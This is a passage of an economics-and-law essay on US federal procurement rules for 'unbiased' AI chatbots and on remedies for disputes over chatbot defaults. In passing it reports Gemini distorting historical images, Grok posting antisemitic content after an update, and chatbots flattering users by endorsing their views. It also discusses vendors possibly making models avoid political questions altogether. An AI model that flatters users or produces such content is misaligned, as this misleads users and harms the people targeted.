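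Only the last of these involves an obvious outsider, and the order gives no example of anyone losing a job or a benefit because of a model. Its three examples are all about answers that users received.

The first is the Gemini episode, in which a model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Those pictures were defective. The order attributes them to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, but Google admitted only that it had tuned the feature, without explaining how.

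In the second example, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images of people of other races. These are matched requests, like the requests for poems about Trump and Biden, so this is also a defect.

The third model told a user not to "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. This answered a moral question, and no record can show that it was inaccurate, so it is a poor example of lost accuracy. People on both sides would probably reject the answer. If so, a different default would please nearly everybody, and the complaint is more like a report of a defect than a partisan dispute.

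Two of the three examples also concern pictures, but the order defines an LLM as a model that produces "natural-language responses" and leaves how to treat other models to later guidance. So a purchasing rule based on the Gemini pictures doesn't automatically cover image generators.

The government can still ask for a neutral model, because a buyer doesn't have to identify an externality to justify what it orders. A fire department can order red trucks without showing that white ones injure anyone. The order rests on this argument. It says the government should "be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

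The comparison with trucks fails in one respect, because an agency may also offer its chatbot to the public. A citizen who asks that chatbot about his pension didn't write the specification and can't take his question to a rival agency. He gets whatever default the government bought, much like someone whose employer makes him use a particular chatbot.

### The two principles and the exception

The first principle, truth-seeking, applies when users ask for factual information or analysis. A model must answer truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty when reliable evidence is incomplete or conflicting. This principle mainly prohibits selling defective answers.

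The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

A model can lean left because of the text it learned from or the annotators who rated its answers, without anyone at the company wanting it to. The ban on "intentionally" encoding judgements wouldn't cover that lean. The ban on manipulation might, but people don't usually describe an accident as manipulation. The principle therefore applies more to company policies, such as Google's tuning, than to the lean that Westwood and his colleagues measured.

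The first half of the exception preserves the distinction between a default and an instruction. An official who asks for a speech in favour of tariffs can get one, because he prompted the judgement himself.

The second half is less clear. A judgement seems to be "readily accessible" if the user can easily find out about it, for instance when a company instructs its model to argue from a conservative or progressive standpoint and displays that instruction on the screen. The order supports this reading, because it lets vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. But a model with an openly declared slant is hardly a "neutral, nonpartisan tool", so the two parts of the principle are in tension.

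Disclosure also has to reach the person who reads the model's answers. If the vendor sends its system prompt to a contracting officer who files it, the clerk using the model learns nothing from it.

Finally, the order makes vendors liable for decommissioning costs, the costs of taking a model out of service, if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms and failed to fix the problem within a reasonable time. This is a large expense but not an externality, since the vendor agreed to it by signing. It works like a warranty, which is a normal way to deal with defects but is harder to price when the buyer and seller disagree about what counts as a fault.

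### The budget office's instructions

On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies how to apply the order. His memo, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

M-26-04 relies mostly on paperwork. Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for four things:

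- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such things as training, known risks and test results
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

For riskier uses, such as a chatbot that serves the public, an agency can ask for more, including system prompts, content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought suggests testing with matched prompts on political topics, as Anthropic did, and asking whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government.

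Vought's memo sets no minimum score for models. He accepts that neutrality matters more for some jobs than for others, and expects truth-seeking to be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must treat the relevant requirements as material, meaning important enough to affect whether a vendor qualifies and gets paid. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to follow the memo for those systems too. The memo expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

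Individual departments then wrote their own instructions. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) reached its contracting officers on 8 May. The Pentagon had already set stricter terms in January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes him as forbidding models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He ordered officials to create benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for buying models. The article also quotes an objection that objectivity is hard to define when a model assesses an enemy's intentions, an assessment that users cannot check against a reference book.

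### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that agencies across the government use, so its wording can affect many purchases at once. On 6 March it published a first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). On 17 June it asked for comments on a revision in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The law firms Jenner & Block, in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), and Crowell & Moring, in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), describe what changed. GSA issued the clause for use at the end of September, and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) quotes the main terms.

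| | March draft | June draft | Issued version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor must do | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | Ensure that it follows them | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively |
| Ideology | No manipulation in favour of dogmas, with DEI as the example, and no intentional partisan judgements | Similar, without the DEI example but with a list of ways to introduce ideology | The ban on partisan judgements is gone, and so are most mentions of the principles |
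| Government tests | At any time, with no duty to disclose the methods | At any time, with disclosure only if bias is the reason for a penalty | The government keeps a right to run automated tests |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no stated cap | The contracting officer sets a cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

The March draft omitted the exception for judgements that a user prompts or can easily discover. It also barred systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, a rule that GSA dropped in June. Baker Botts, another law firm, objected that the March draft gave no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. This matters for people who didn't choose the model. For example, a vendor might test a recruitment model to see whether it marks down applicants of one race. The test is meant to protect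 those applicants, but a contracting officer might see it as DEI.

The stricter wording in June drew strong opposition. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, said the principles were infeasible to implement and asked GSA to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed ones. It argued that nobody can guarantee factual accuracy because models are "inherently probabilistic", according to NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, didn't believe the companies were confused. He compared a chatbot with a textbook and asked whether both would give him the same information. But he conceded that the government still had work to do on how to enforce neutrality.

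Thayer's comparison works for questions like the date of a battle, but textbooks don't settle whether to keep the death penalty. The companies' objection is therefore stronger for neutrality than for truthfulness. A vendor can't promise that a model will never make a factual mistake, but both sides can usually recognise one.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among more than 75 commenters. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, raised another objection, writing that firms that resell other companies' models generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. The developer controls the training, though the reseller may control a system prompt.

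The issued clause meets many of these objections. Its main duty now concerns factual answers, which makes it closer to an ordinary promise about quality. But the government can still check models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The word "unsolicited" partly replaces the missing exception, because it excludes content such as a speech that an official asked for. It still covers what the model adds without an instruction, so GSA has in effect reserved the right to test defaults.

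The result will depend heavily on the test, as it did when a critic reran the *Washington Post*'s experiment without its instructions. A vendor could pass one test and fail another with the same model.

A similar problem affects the vendor's duty to report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias in the output. Suppose a vendor moves its default to the right, past the point that Democrats consider balanced but not as far as Republicans would like. A Democrat would expect a report, while a Republican would say that bias had fallen. The vendor can't decide whether to report the change until it knows whose idea of balance the government uses.

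Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports that some of the earlier commenters welcomed the issued version but still worried about how it would work in practice. The clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to add it to its main multi-vendor contracts on 6 November, with a formal rulemaking to follow.

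The Pentagon went back to the original wording almost immediately. In a memo of 20 October, its contracting chief, John Tenaglia, told officials that compliance with the order and M-26-04 was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) explains that he supplied three templates, for choosing which documents to request, asking vendors for them and writing the principles into contracts. Officials may adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that vendors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the rules. A company that sells the same model through GSA and to the Pentagon may therefore have to make different promises about it.

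### Could a federal contract change everybody's chatbot?

Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told NOTUS that developers who change a system to satisfy federal contracts may not want to maintain a separate one for consumers. If he is right, the order itself creates a spillover, because these terms could affect people who have no dealings with the government.

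The earlier example of a chatbot with 100 subscribers shows how this could happen. The price is $10 a month and the company offers default A. Under A, 60 subscribers each gain $20 and the other 40 each gain $2. Under B, the 60 would each gain $10 and the 40 would each gain $15. Suppose a federal agency offers the company a contract that requires default B. A separate version for the agency would cost $50 a month to maintain, while giving everybody B would cost the company nothing, because all the subscribers would stay.

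The company saves $50 by switching everybody to B. The 60 lose $600 in total and the 40 gain $520, so subscribers as a group lose $80, which is more than the company saves. If a separate version cost $100, the company would save more than subscribers lose. A spillover of this kind can therefore be efficient even though it leaves the 60 worse off.

If the term really changes the public version, Anex-Ries's claim fits the narrow definition of an externality. The government agreed on the term with the vendor, and the subscribers neither took part in that agreement nor received compensation for its effects. The government could also delete the term, which satisfies Buchanan and Stubblebine's condition that somebody must control the activity. We might doubt that this is an externality because the subscribers are still customers whose product suits other people better. But the radio listeners in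 Waldfogel's study only had different tastes, while the government negotiated a term. The same claim about a large bank that insisted on cautious answers and got them for everyone would also fit the definition.

The effect that the order's critics fear would also benefit people who prefer the new default. The order's opening lines refer to Americans who learn new skills from AI. Apart from those who use an agency's chatbot, these Americans use versions that the government didn't buy, so the order can improve what they read only through this effect.

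Whether there is such an effect depends on how vendors comply:

| How the vendor complies | Effect on the public version |
|---|---|
| It hands over documents about the existing model | None |
| It adds a system prompt to the government's copy | None |
| It trains a separate model for agencies | None, unless it later reuses the work |
| It retrains the model that everyone uses | The default changes for everyone who hasn't overridden it |
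| It stops selling to the government | None, but agencies lose a product |

The official texts suggest different answers on whether training matters. The order calls for models "developed in accordance with" the principles, which suggests that it does. But M-26-04 includes customisable system instructions among the controls an agency can ask about, and GSA's March draft provided for tests of the system "as deployed and configured for government users". A vendor could pass such a test by changing only the government's copy.

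Ownership rules complicate the choice. The March draft would have given the government exclusive use of anything a vendor developed specifically for it, including a customised model, so a vendor that trained a neutral model for an agency couldn't have sold it to the public. This would have stopped one kind of spillover, but it also would have given vendors a reason to change their general model first and keep the rights to the change. The Business Software Alliance warned that similar terms in the June draft could lead contractors to build special versions for the government and update them less often. In that case, the public would keep its default and federal employees would get an older product.

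Separate versions are possible. In June 2025, before Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. It built them for reasons other than political neutrality, such as handling classified material, so we can't infer from this how a vendor would respond to the principles.

To show that the order changed public models, researchers would need to ask those models the same questions before and after vendors accepted the new terms, and compare the changes with those at companies that don't sell to the government. Suppose a measure of slant fell from 17 to 10 among federal vendors and from 16 to 12 among other companies. The estimated effect of the federal terms would be 3 points, the difference between the vendors' 7-point drop and the other companies' 4-point drop. Evidence from inside a company, such as an instruction to retrain the shared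 model for a federal contract, would be even stronger.

Timing alone is weak evidence about whether the order changed public models. OpenAI published its measurements of political bias in October 2025, three months after the order, but it had promised in February 2023 to fix ChatGPT's biases. It also had customers to please, and a company might have changed its model early because it expected new rules. Anex-Ries offers a forecast, and the NOTUS article gives no example of a company that changed its public model to satisfy a federal contract. The mechanism he describes is plausible, but its effect on public models still needs to be measured.

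The penalties make the mechanism more plausible. Vendors could face lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called this "a huge penalty" for "such a mushy framework". A vendor that fears a penalty it can't predict might make its model avoid political questions altogether. If it made that change in the shared model, users of every political persuasion would lose those answers.

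### The government as a buyer of speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that under the First Amendment, a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. If a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech, a law requiring every chatbot to be neutral would face a serious challenge. Courts haven't settled whether those answers are the developer's speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

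The government replies that it is choosing a product for its own use. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning while forbidding doctors in the programme to counsel patients about abortion. By the same reasoning, an agency may pay for neutral answers without having to pay for partisan ones, and a developer who dislikes the terms can sell elsewhere.

Critics can answer that the order doesn't treat all viewpoints alike, because it calls DEI a dogma but names no conservative idea. They can also cite *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV on condition that they adopt a policy against prostitution. The Court struck down the condition because it controlled what the groups said outside the government-funded programme.

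The constitutional question therefore depends partly on the same facts as the economic one. The government's position is strong if a vendor can comply by adding a system prompt to the government's copy, because the vendor remains free to sell any other version to the public. It is weaker if the vendor must change how it develops the model that everyone uses. In an intermediate case, the terms allow a separate version but the vendor keeps one model to save money. There would still be a spillover onto private users, but a court might well attribute it to the vendor's business decision and find no violation.

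The later documents help the government's case because M-26-04 and the June draft removed DEI as the named example, and GSA's issued clause dropped the ban on partisan judgements. But vague terms can hide discrimination between viewpoints. Tillipman asked whether "whoever is in power" would decide what counts as truthful. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked on AI policy for the Biden administration, believes the ambiguity is deliberate and lets the current administration control companies. A later president could use the same words against a model he considered too conservative.

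A contractor also has some protection for opinions unrelated to its product. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which involved a rubbish collector who had criticised the commissioners of a Kansas county he worked for, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors when a government ends their contracts to punish them for speaking on public matters. Trump's dispute with Anthropic raises a similar issue. He called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" after it asked the Pentagon not to use its systems for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 he told agencies to stop using its products, and lawsuits followed. A buyer can reject a supplier's conditions, but that is different from punishing the supplier for its opinions, and Trump's remark makes it harder to tell which he was doing. Neither motive would show that Claude's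 answers are slanted.

### Beyond procurement

Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on the same day Vought issued M-26-04. The order extended the argument about truthful outputs beyond government purchases. In it, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

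The order's main example was a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms. Trump argued that the law might force models to give false results in order to avoid different outcomes for different groups.

The two sides are talking about different people. Colorado's law is meant to protect, for instance, a job applicant whom an employer rejects on a model's advice. She didn't choose the model, so if it marked her down because of her race, her loss is an externality in the narrow sense. The federal argument concerns the employer, who paid for an accurate ranking and may get an altered one, so it is a complaint about a defect. Both sides can be right about the same model, and a rule that helps the applicant may harm the employer, or the reverse. But if the original ranking was wrong about her, correcting it would help them both.

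The FTC proposed its policy statement in July 2026. According to NOTUS, the statement warns that companies may break the law by steering a model's outputs, even if they do so to comply with a state law. One example is training a model to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions. The FTC reasons that this would "abuse consumer trust", so the injured person is again the user.

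A consumer protection rule would also go further than the July 2025 order by applying to companies that never sell to the government, although Trump had written a year earlier that the government should hesitate to regulate such models. The government could no longer use a purchaser's defence under the First Amendment. The FTC would have to argue that it was stopping companies from misleading their customers, which is easier to show for a false date than for an opinion about justice. A vendor could not avoid the rule by making a separate version for federal agencies, so changing public defaults would be the intended result of the policy rather than a side effect of a contract.

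## Which remedy fits which diagnosis

A rule that changes every company's default can settle a dispute over the default, but it does little for a user whose clear request the chatbot ignored, or for someone a false answer has already harmed. Each kind of complaint needs its own remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Repairing a defect

The user who asked Gemini for a white veterinarian had already said what he wanted, and a settings menu would only have let him say it again. The company has to fix the model, then check that the fix worked and didn't break something else. After the Gemini episode, for example, a tester should ask for images of the Founding Fathers and also of "a person walking a dog", because a crude fix for the first could remove the variety that Google wanted in the second.

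The company should keep such requests and rerun them before every release. According to xAI, Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 followed an update that brought back old instructions, so a fault can return after a company thinks it has fixed it. Withdrawing a feature during repairs also affects users whose requests it would have handled well. Gemini's users couldn't generate any pictures of people for about six months.

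### Settings and the people who never open them

Personalisation can end a disagreement over a uniformly provided good, but repair can't, because the product already works as the company intended. In the earlier example of 100 subscribers, offering separate versions raised the total gain by $520 a month compared with giving everyone default A, and all of the increase went to the 40 who disliked A.

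ChatGPT's settings mostly affect how it talks. In September 2026, users could choose the default personality or Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical, none of which was political. OpenAI says the personalities change the chatbot's style and tone, but not what it can do or the safety rules it follows. For example, the Cynical version answers a question about how photosynthesis works by remarking that plants eating sunlight is "frankly showing off", while the Efficient one just describes the chemistry.

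OpenAI added finer controls to ChatGPT in December 2025 for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes them as a way to adjust the "vibe" while keeping the same capabilities.

Users who want a conservative or progressive default have to write it themselves. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes custom instructions, which apply to new conversations and let users say what the chatbot should know about them and how they want it to respond. Because political even-handedness is a user-level default, an explicit instruction should override it. But only people who know about this option and can put their wishes into words can use it.

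Many people probably won't change the setting. The usability researcher Jared Spool reported in *Do users change their settings?* (2011) that fewer than 5% of the Microsoft Word users he surveyed had changed any setting. If only 5% of the 40 dissatisfied subscribers switched, two people would gain $13 each, and personalisation would add $26 a month instead of $520. People with strong political views may be keener to switch than people who dislike a toolbar, so 5% could be too low. A company could avoid the problem by asking every new user once to choose a setting.

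A chatbot could also guess the user's politics, as ChatGPT already does from custom instructions and memory, but guesses can be crude. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, the researchers did not tell ChatGPT where the user lived, yet its answers mostly reflected American views and even recommended going to church. Answers can also differ without anyone choosing the difference. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with several personas, cites a finding that Google's Bard declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. Russian speakers therefore got a different default without having any more choice over it than English speakers had.

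### Personalisation within limits

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, wants companies to go much further than tone. Her objection to pooled training is that it serves minorities badly, and that one person can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. Gârbacea compares a single model to a single shoe size and proposes that models learn what each person prefers, within limits that no preference can move:

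| What the model might adapt | Gârbacea's rule |
|---|---|
| Tone, length, format, level of expertise | Adapt freely |
| Value-laden or emotionally charged topics, vulnerable users | Adapt only with openness, user control and ways to contest the result |
| Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties | Keep the same for everyone |

The shared-standards objection is that nobody could audit such a system. If every user has a different model, a regulator can't say how "the" chatbot behaves, and two people who receive different treatment may never find out. Gârbacea replies that a company doesn't have to choose between personalization and shared standards, because it can vary style and emphasis while holding accuracy and safety constant. She adds that current models already behave inconsistently.

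Her reply is convincing for a short menu of personalities, because an auditor can put the same 500 questions to each of seven personalities and check that the answers agree on the facts. It is weaker for preferences that the model learns in conversation, because an auditor can only sample from millions of profiles and may miss the ones that go wrong.

The limits on what a model may adapt are also hard to apply to politics. Gârbacea lets a model adapt its emphasis, which she treats as having mainly internal effects, but requires it always to avoid harm to others, which she treats as an external effect. A political slant, however, is often a matter of emphasis. A chatbot that gives a voter only arguments for rent control, all of them true, passes the accuracy test, but her vote still affects her neighbours. Gârbacea's answer is to keep showing users a range of views, which she expects many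 of them to want. For users who don't want this, part of the complaint would remain.

Users' own choices may make the problem worse. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* reports a finding that flattering chatbots endorse people's beliefs and opinions almost 50% more than humans judging the same situation, and that users trust and prefer such chatbots. But a single shared model can also narrow opinion. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

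### When competition serves the user

A dissatisfied user can also change companies. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can sometimes work even if no company shares his views. In its example, a doctor consults AI models made by drug companies, each of which wants her to prescribe its own drug.

In an invented example, drug X is worth 6 to the doctor and drug Y is worth 4. The maker of X values a prescription for X at 9 and one for Y at 1, while the maker of Y values them at 3 and 7. Neither company shares her values, but the average of theirs is 6 for X and 4 for Y, the same as hers. The theorem's market condition is that some weighted mix of the companies' values, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's.

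Suppose the doctor tries both companies' models, keeps the more useful one, and still gets worse advice than a model built purely for her would give. Either company could win her over by offering that ideal model. If neither wants to, both must like the present outcome at least as much as the ideal one. Her values are the average of theirs, so she must like it at least as much too, which contradicts the assumption that she is worse off. So when neither company can gain by changing its model, she does about as well as she would with the ideal one.

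The argument fails if both companies want her to prescribe Y, because no such mix would rank X first. Likewise, competition would not protect a conservative if every AI company wanted to move its users to the left. Researchers have measured a similar lean in most chatbots, but this doesn't prove that the companies want to move their users. A company whose model leans left by accident may be happy to sell a conservative version.

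Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the result to many users with different values. Their condition has two parts:

- Each company's aims must divide into separate aims for each user, so that what it wants from one person doesn't depend on what another does.
- Each user's values must be close to a mix, with no negative weights, of the companies' aims for that user.

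If companies can also offer each user a different model, every user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model that draws only on information the companies share. She falls short by at most 2ε₁ + 2ε₂μ, where ε₁ is the error in matching her values, ε₂ is the error in dividing up the companies' aims, and μ is larger when the companies that matter to her give her little weight. Only some of the companies have to meet the condition.

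This guarantee can disappear with one model for everybody. In a simplified version of their example, two users need the same fact. Company 1 gains one point if user 1 acts on it, but two points if user 2 stays uninformed and does nothing. Company 2's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. Each company gets one point if it tells everyone but two if both stay silent, so both stay silent and both users lose. With separate models, company 1 could inform user 1 and company 2 could inform user 2.

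Both teams checked the market condition against American opinion surveys. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, a weighted mix of language models matched individual people's answers better than the best single model. In the later work, adding models improved the match for whole groups, but among ideological groups "very conservative" people were consistently the hardest to match. These tests covered only the condition. The researchers simulated competition separately, with invented values and film ratings, and found that going from one company to two often helped the user considerably.

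Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. It assumes that users can judge which model serves them best, which may not hold for people who prefer flattery. The theorems also leave out spillovers, since each user's welfare depends only on her own action. Under these assumptions, a user who wanted help with a smear campaign would be served well, even though the campaign would harm its target.

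### A fair rule for a single default

A company still has to choose a default for people who never change it, and a public account such as Grok's can give only one answer in each thread. Choosing the default with the highest total value can leave the same minority worse off every time, the reason for a welfare floor like the one Wojtowicz and colleagues tested.

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study another minimum standard called uplift, which an algorithm meets if every type of user does better with it than alone. Both defaults in the subscriber example meet it, since even the 40 gain $2 a month under A. Uplift can therefore rule out a default, but it may not determine which of two acceptable ones is better. Song and colleagues also found cases where only an algorithm with some randomness benefits everyone. A chatbot might, for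 instance, randomize which side's argument comes first. However, their model describes people who misjudge what they like, an assumption they consider more natural for films than for politics.

A company can begin with changes that both sides welcome, such as the neutral instruction in the experiment by Westwood and his colleagues. For changes that only one side wants, it can at least publish its rule and apply it whichever side benefits.

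### Limits that protect outsiders

User settings can't fix a spillover that harms other people, because the person who chooses the setting doesn't bear the loss. Someone who wants to deceive others is the most likely to switch off an optional safeguard, so the safeguard has to apply whatever the user prefers.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways to impose such limits: liability, which makes the injurer pay after the harm, and regulation, which sets rules in advance. Liability lets a company choose its own precautions, which is useful when it understands the risks better than a regulator does. It works badly when victims are unlikely to sue or the injurer can't pay. Starbuck's complaints suit liability fairly well because he could name the statements and the companies. An engineer who loses a job because an employer has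 seen thousands of stereotyped pictures is unlikely to sue. If better evidence confirmed that kind of harm, regulation such as compulsory testing would suit it better.

Liability also affects people who have done nothing wrong. If a company had to pay for every false sentence about a living person, it might stop its chatbot from discussing living people at all. If it had to pay only for demonstrated losses, it would have less reason to do so.

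Disclosure protects outsiders only if it reaches them. A label on a generated picture can reach them, unlike the system prompts that vendors may give federal agencies under the 2025 order.

### When the right response may be to do nothing

Some people dislike what a chatbot tells strangers but are not otherwise harmed by it. John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason for not acting on such complaints. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that a person's attachment to his own opinion should count for more than someone else's offence at it, just as an owner's wish to keep his purse counts for more than a thief's wish to take it. Restricting a chatbot to please the people who complain would deny others answers they want, even though the people complaining never have to read them. It would also give people a reason to exaggerate their outrage, and the other side could demand a restriction of its own.

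One argument against this view is that displeasure is a real loss of welfare, as Kaplow and Shavell hold. If a small change would please millions of outsiders and hardly bother any user, ignoring them seems wasteful. Another argument comes from the judge Patrick Devlin, who wrote in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965) that a society depends on a shared morality and may protect it even from private conduct. Hart replied that Devlin offered no evidence that societies collapse when their morals change. If Devlin were right, the complaint would be about a spillover and would need the same kind of evidence as any other spillover claim.

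The case for doing nothing is strongest when the alternative is government compulsion. A company may make a business decision to change a default because many people dislike it, even if it has harmed no one, just as a shop may stop selling a magazine that its neighbours find vulgar.

### When one remedy undoes another

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot for political questions. Each values balanced answers at $15 a month and answers from his own side at $20. Some users repeat misleading claims, which costs other people $1 a month in time and money for each user who gets balanced answers and $8 for each user who gets one-sided ones. A compromise version argues the user's side first but states the same facts to everyone and includes the best opposing argument. Each user values it at $18 a month, and it costs outsiders $2 per user.

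| Arrangement | Value to users | Disagreement loss | Cost to outsiders | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answers for everyone | $1,500 | $500 | $100 | $1,400 |
| Each user's own side | $2,000 | $0 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Own side first, within limits | $1,800 | $200 | $200 | $1,600 |

Separate settings eliminate the disagreement loss of $500 but add $700 to the spillover. The compromise does best here because most of the harm comes from what the limits exclude. With other figures it might not, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real chatbot.

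Separate settings can also reduce a spillover. In the earlier election estimate, a shared lean moved 3% of 60,000 voters, or 1,800 votes, in one direction. If 36,000 of those voters used left-leaning settings, 24,000 used right-leaning ones, and each setting still moved 3% of its users, the shifts of 1,080 and 720 votes would partly cancel, leaving a net shift of 360. The real figure could be smaller, since many people would choose the side they already vote for. Critics who fear a biased election might therefore welcome these settings, even though the settings alarm those who fear that neighbours will no longer agree on basic facts.

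### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If a regulator in this example wrongly blames one-sided answers for the extra $700 of harm and requires balance for everyone, users lose $500 a month and no outsider gains. If a company makes the opposite mistake and offers unrestricted choice when the harm is real, the net value is $200 lower than with balanced answers and $400 lower than with the compromise.

When the evidence is uncertain, the better policy depends on how likely the harm is. On these figures, balanced answers for everyone beat unrestricted choice only if the probability of harm is above 5/7, or about 71%. The compromise beats unrestricted choice once the probability passes one third. Evidence of a spillover can therefore be strong enough to justify modest limits but too weak to justify balanced answers for everyone.

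These totals give equal weight to a dollar lost by an outsider and a dollar gained by a user. Anyone who thinks outsiders deserve more protection, because they never agreed to the risk, would accept limits at a lower probability.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily people notice them. Users who lose a setting they liked will complain or leave, but outsiders who are harmed may not know what caused it. A company that judges its policy by complaints will therefore tend to offer too much choice where outsiders are at risk.
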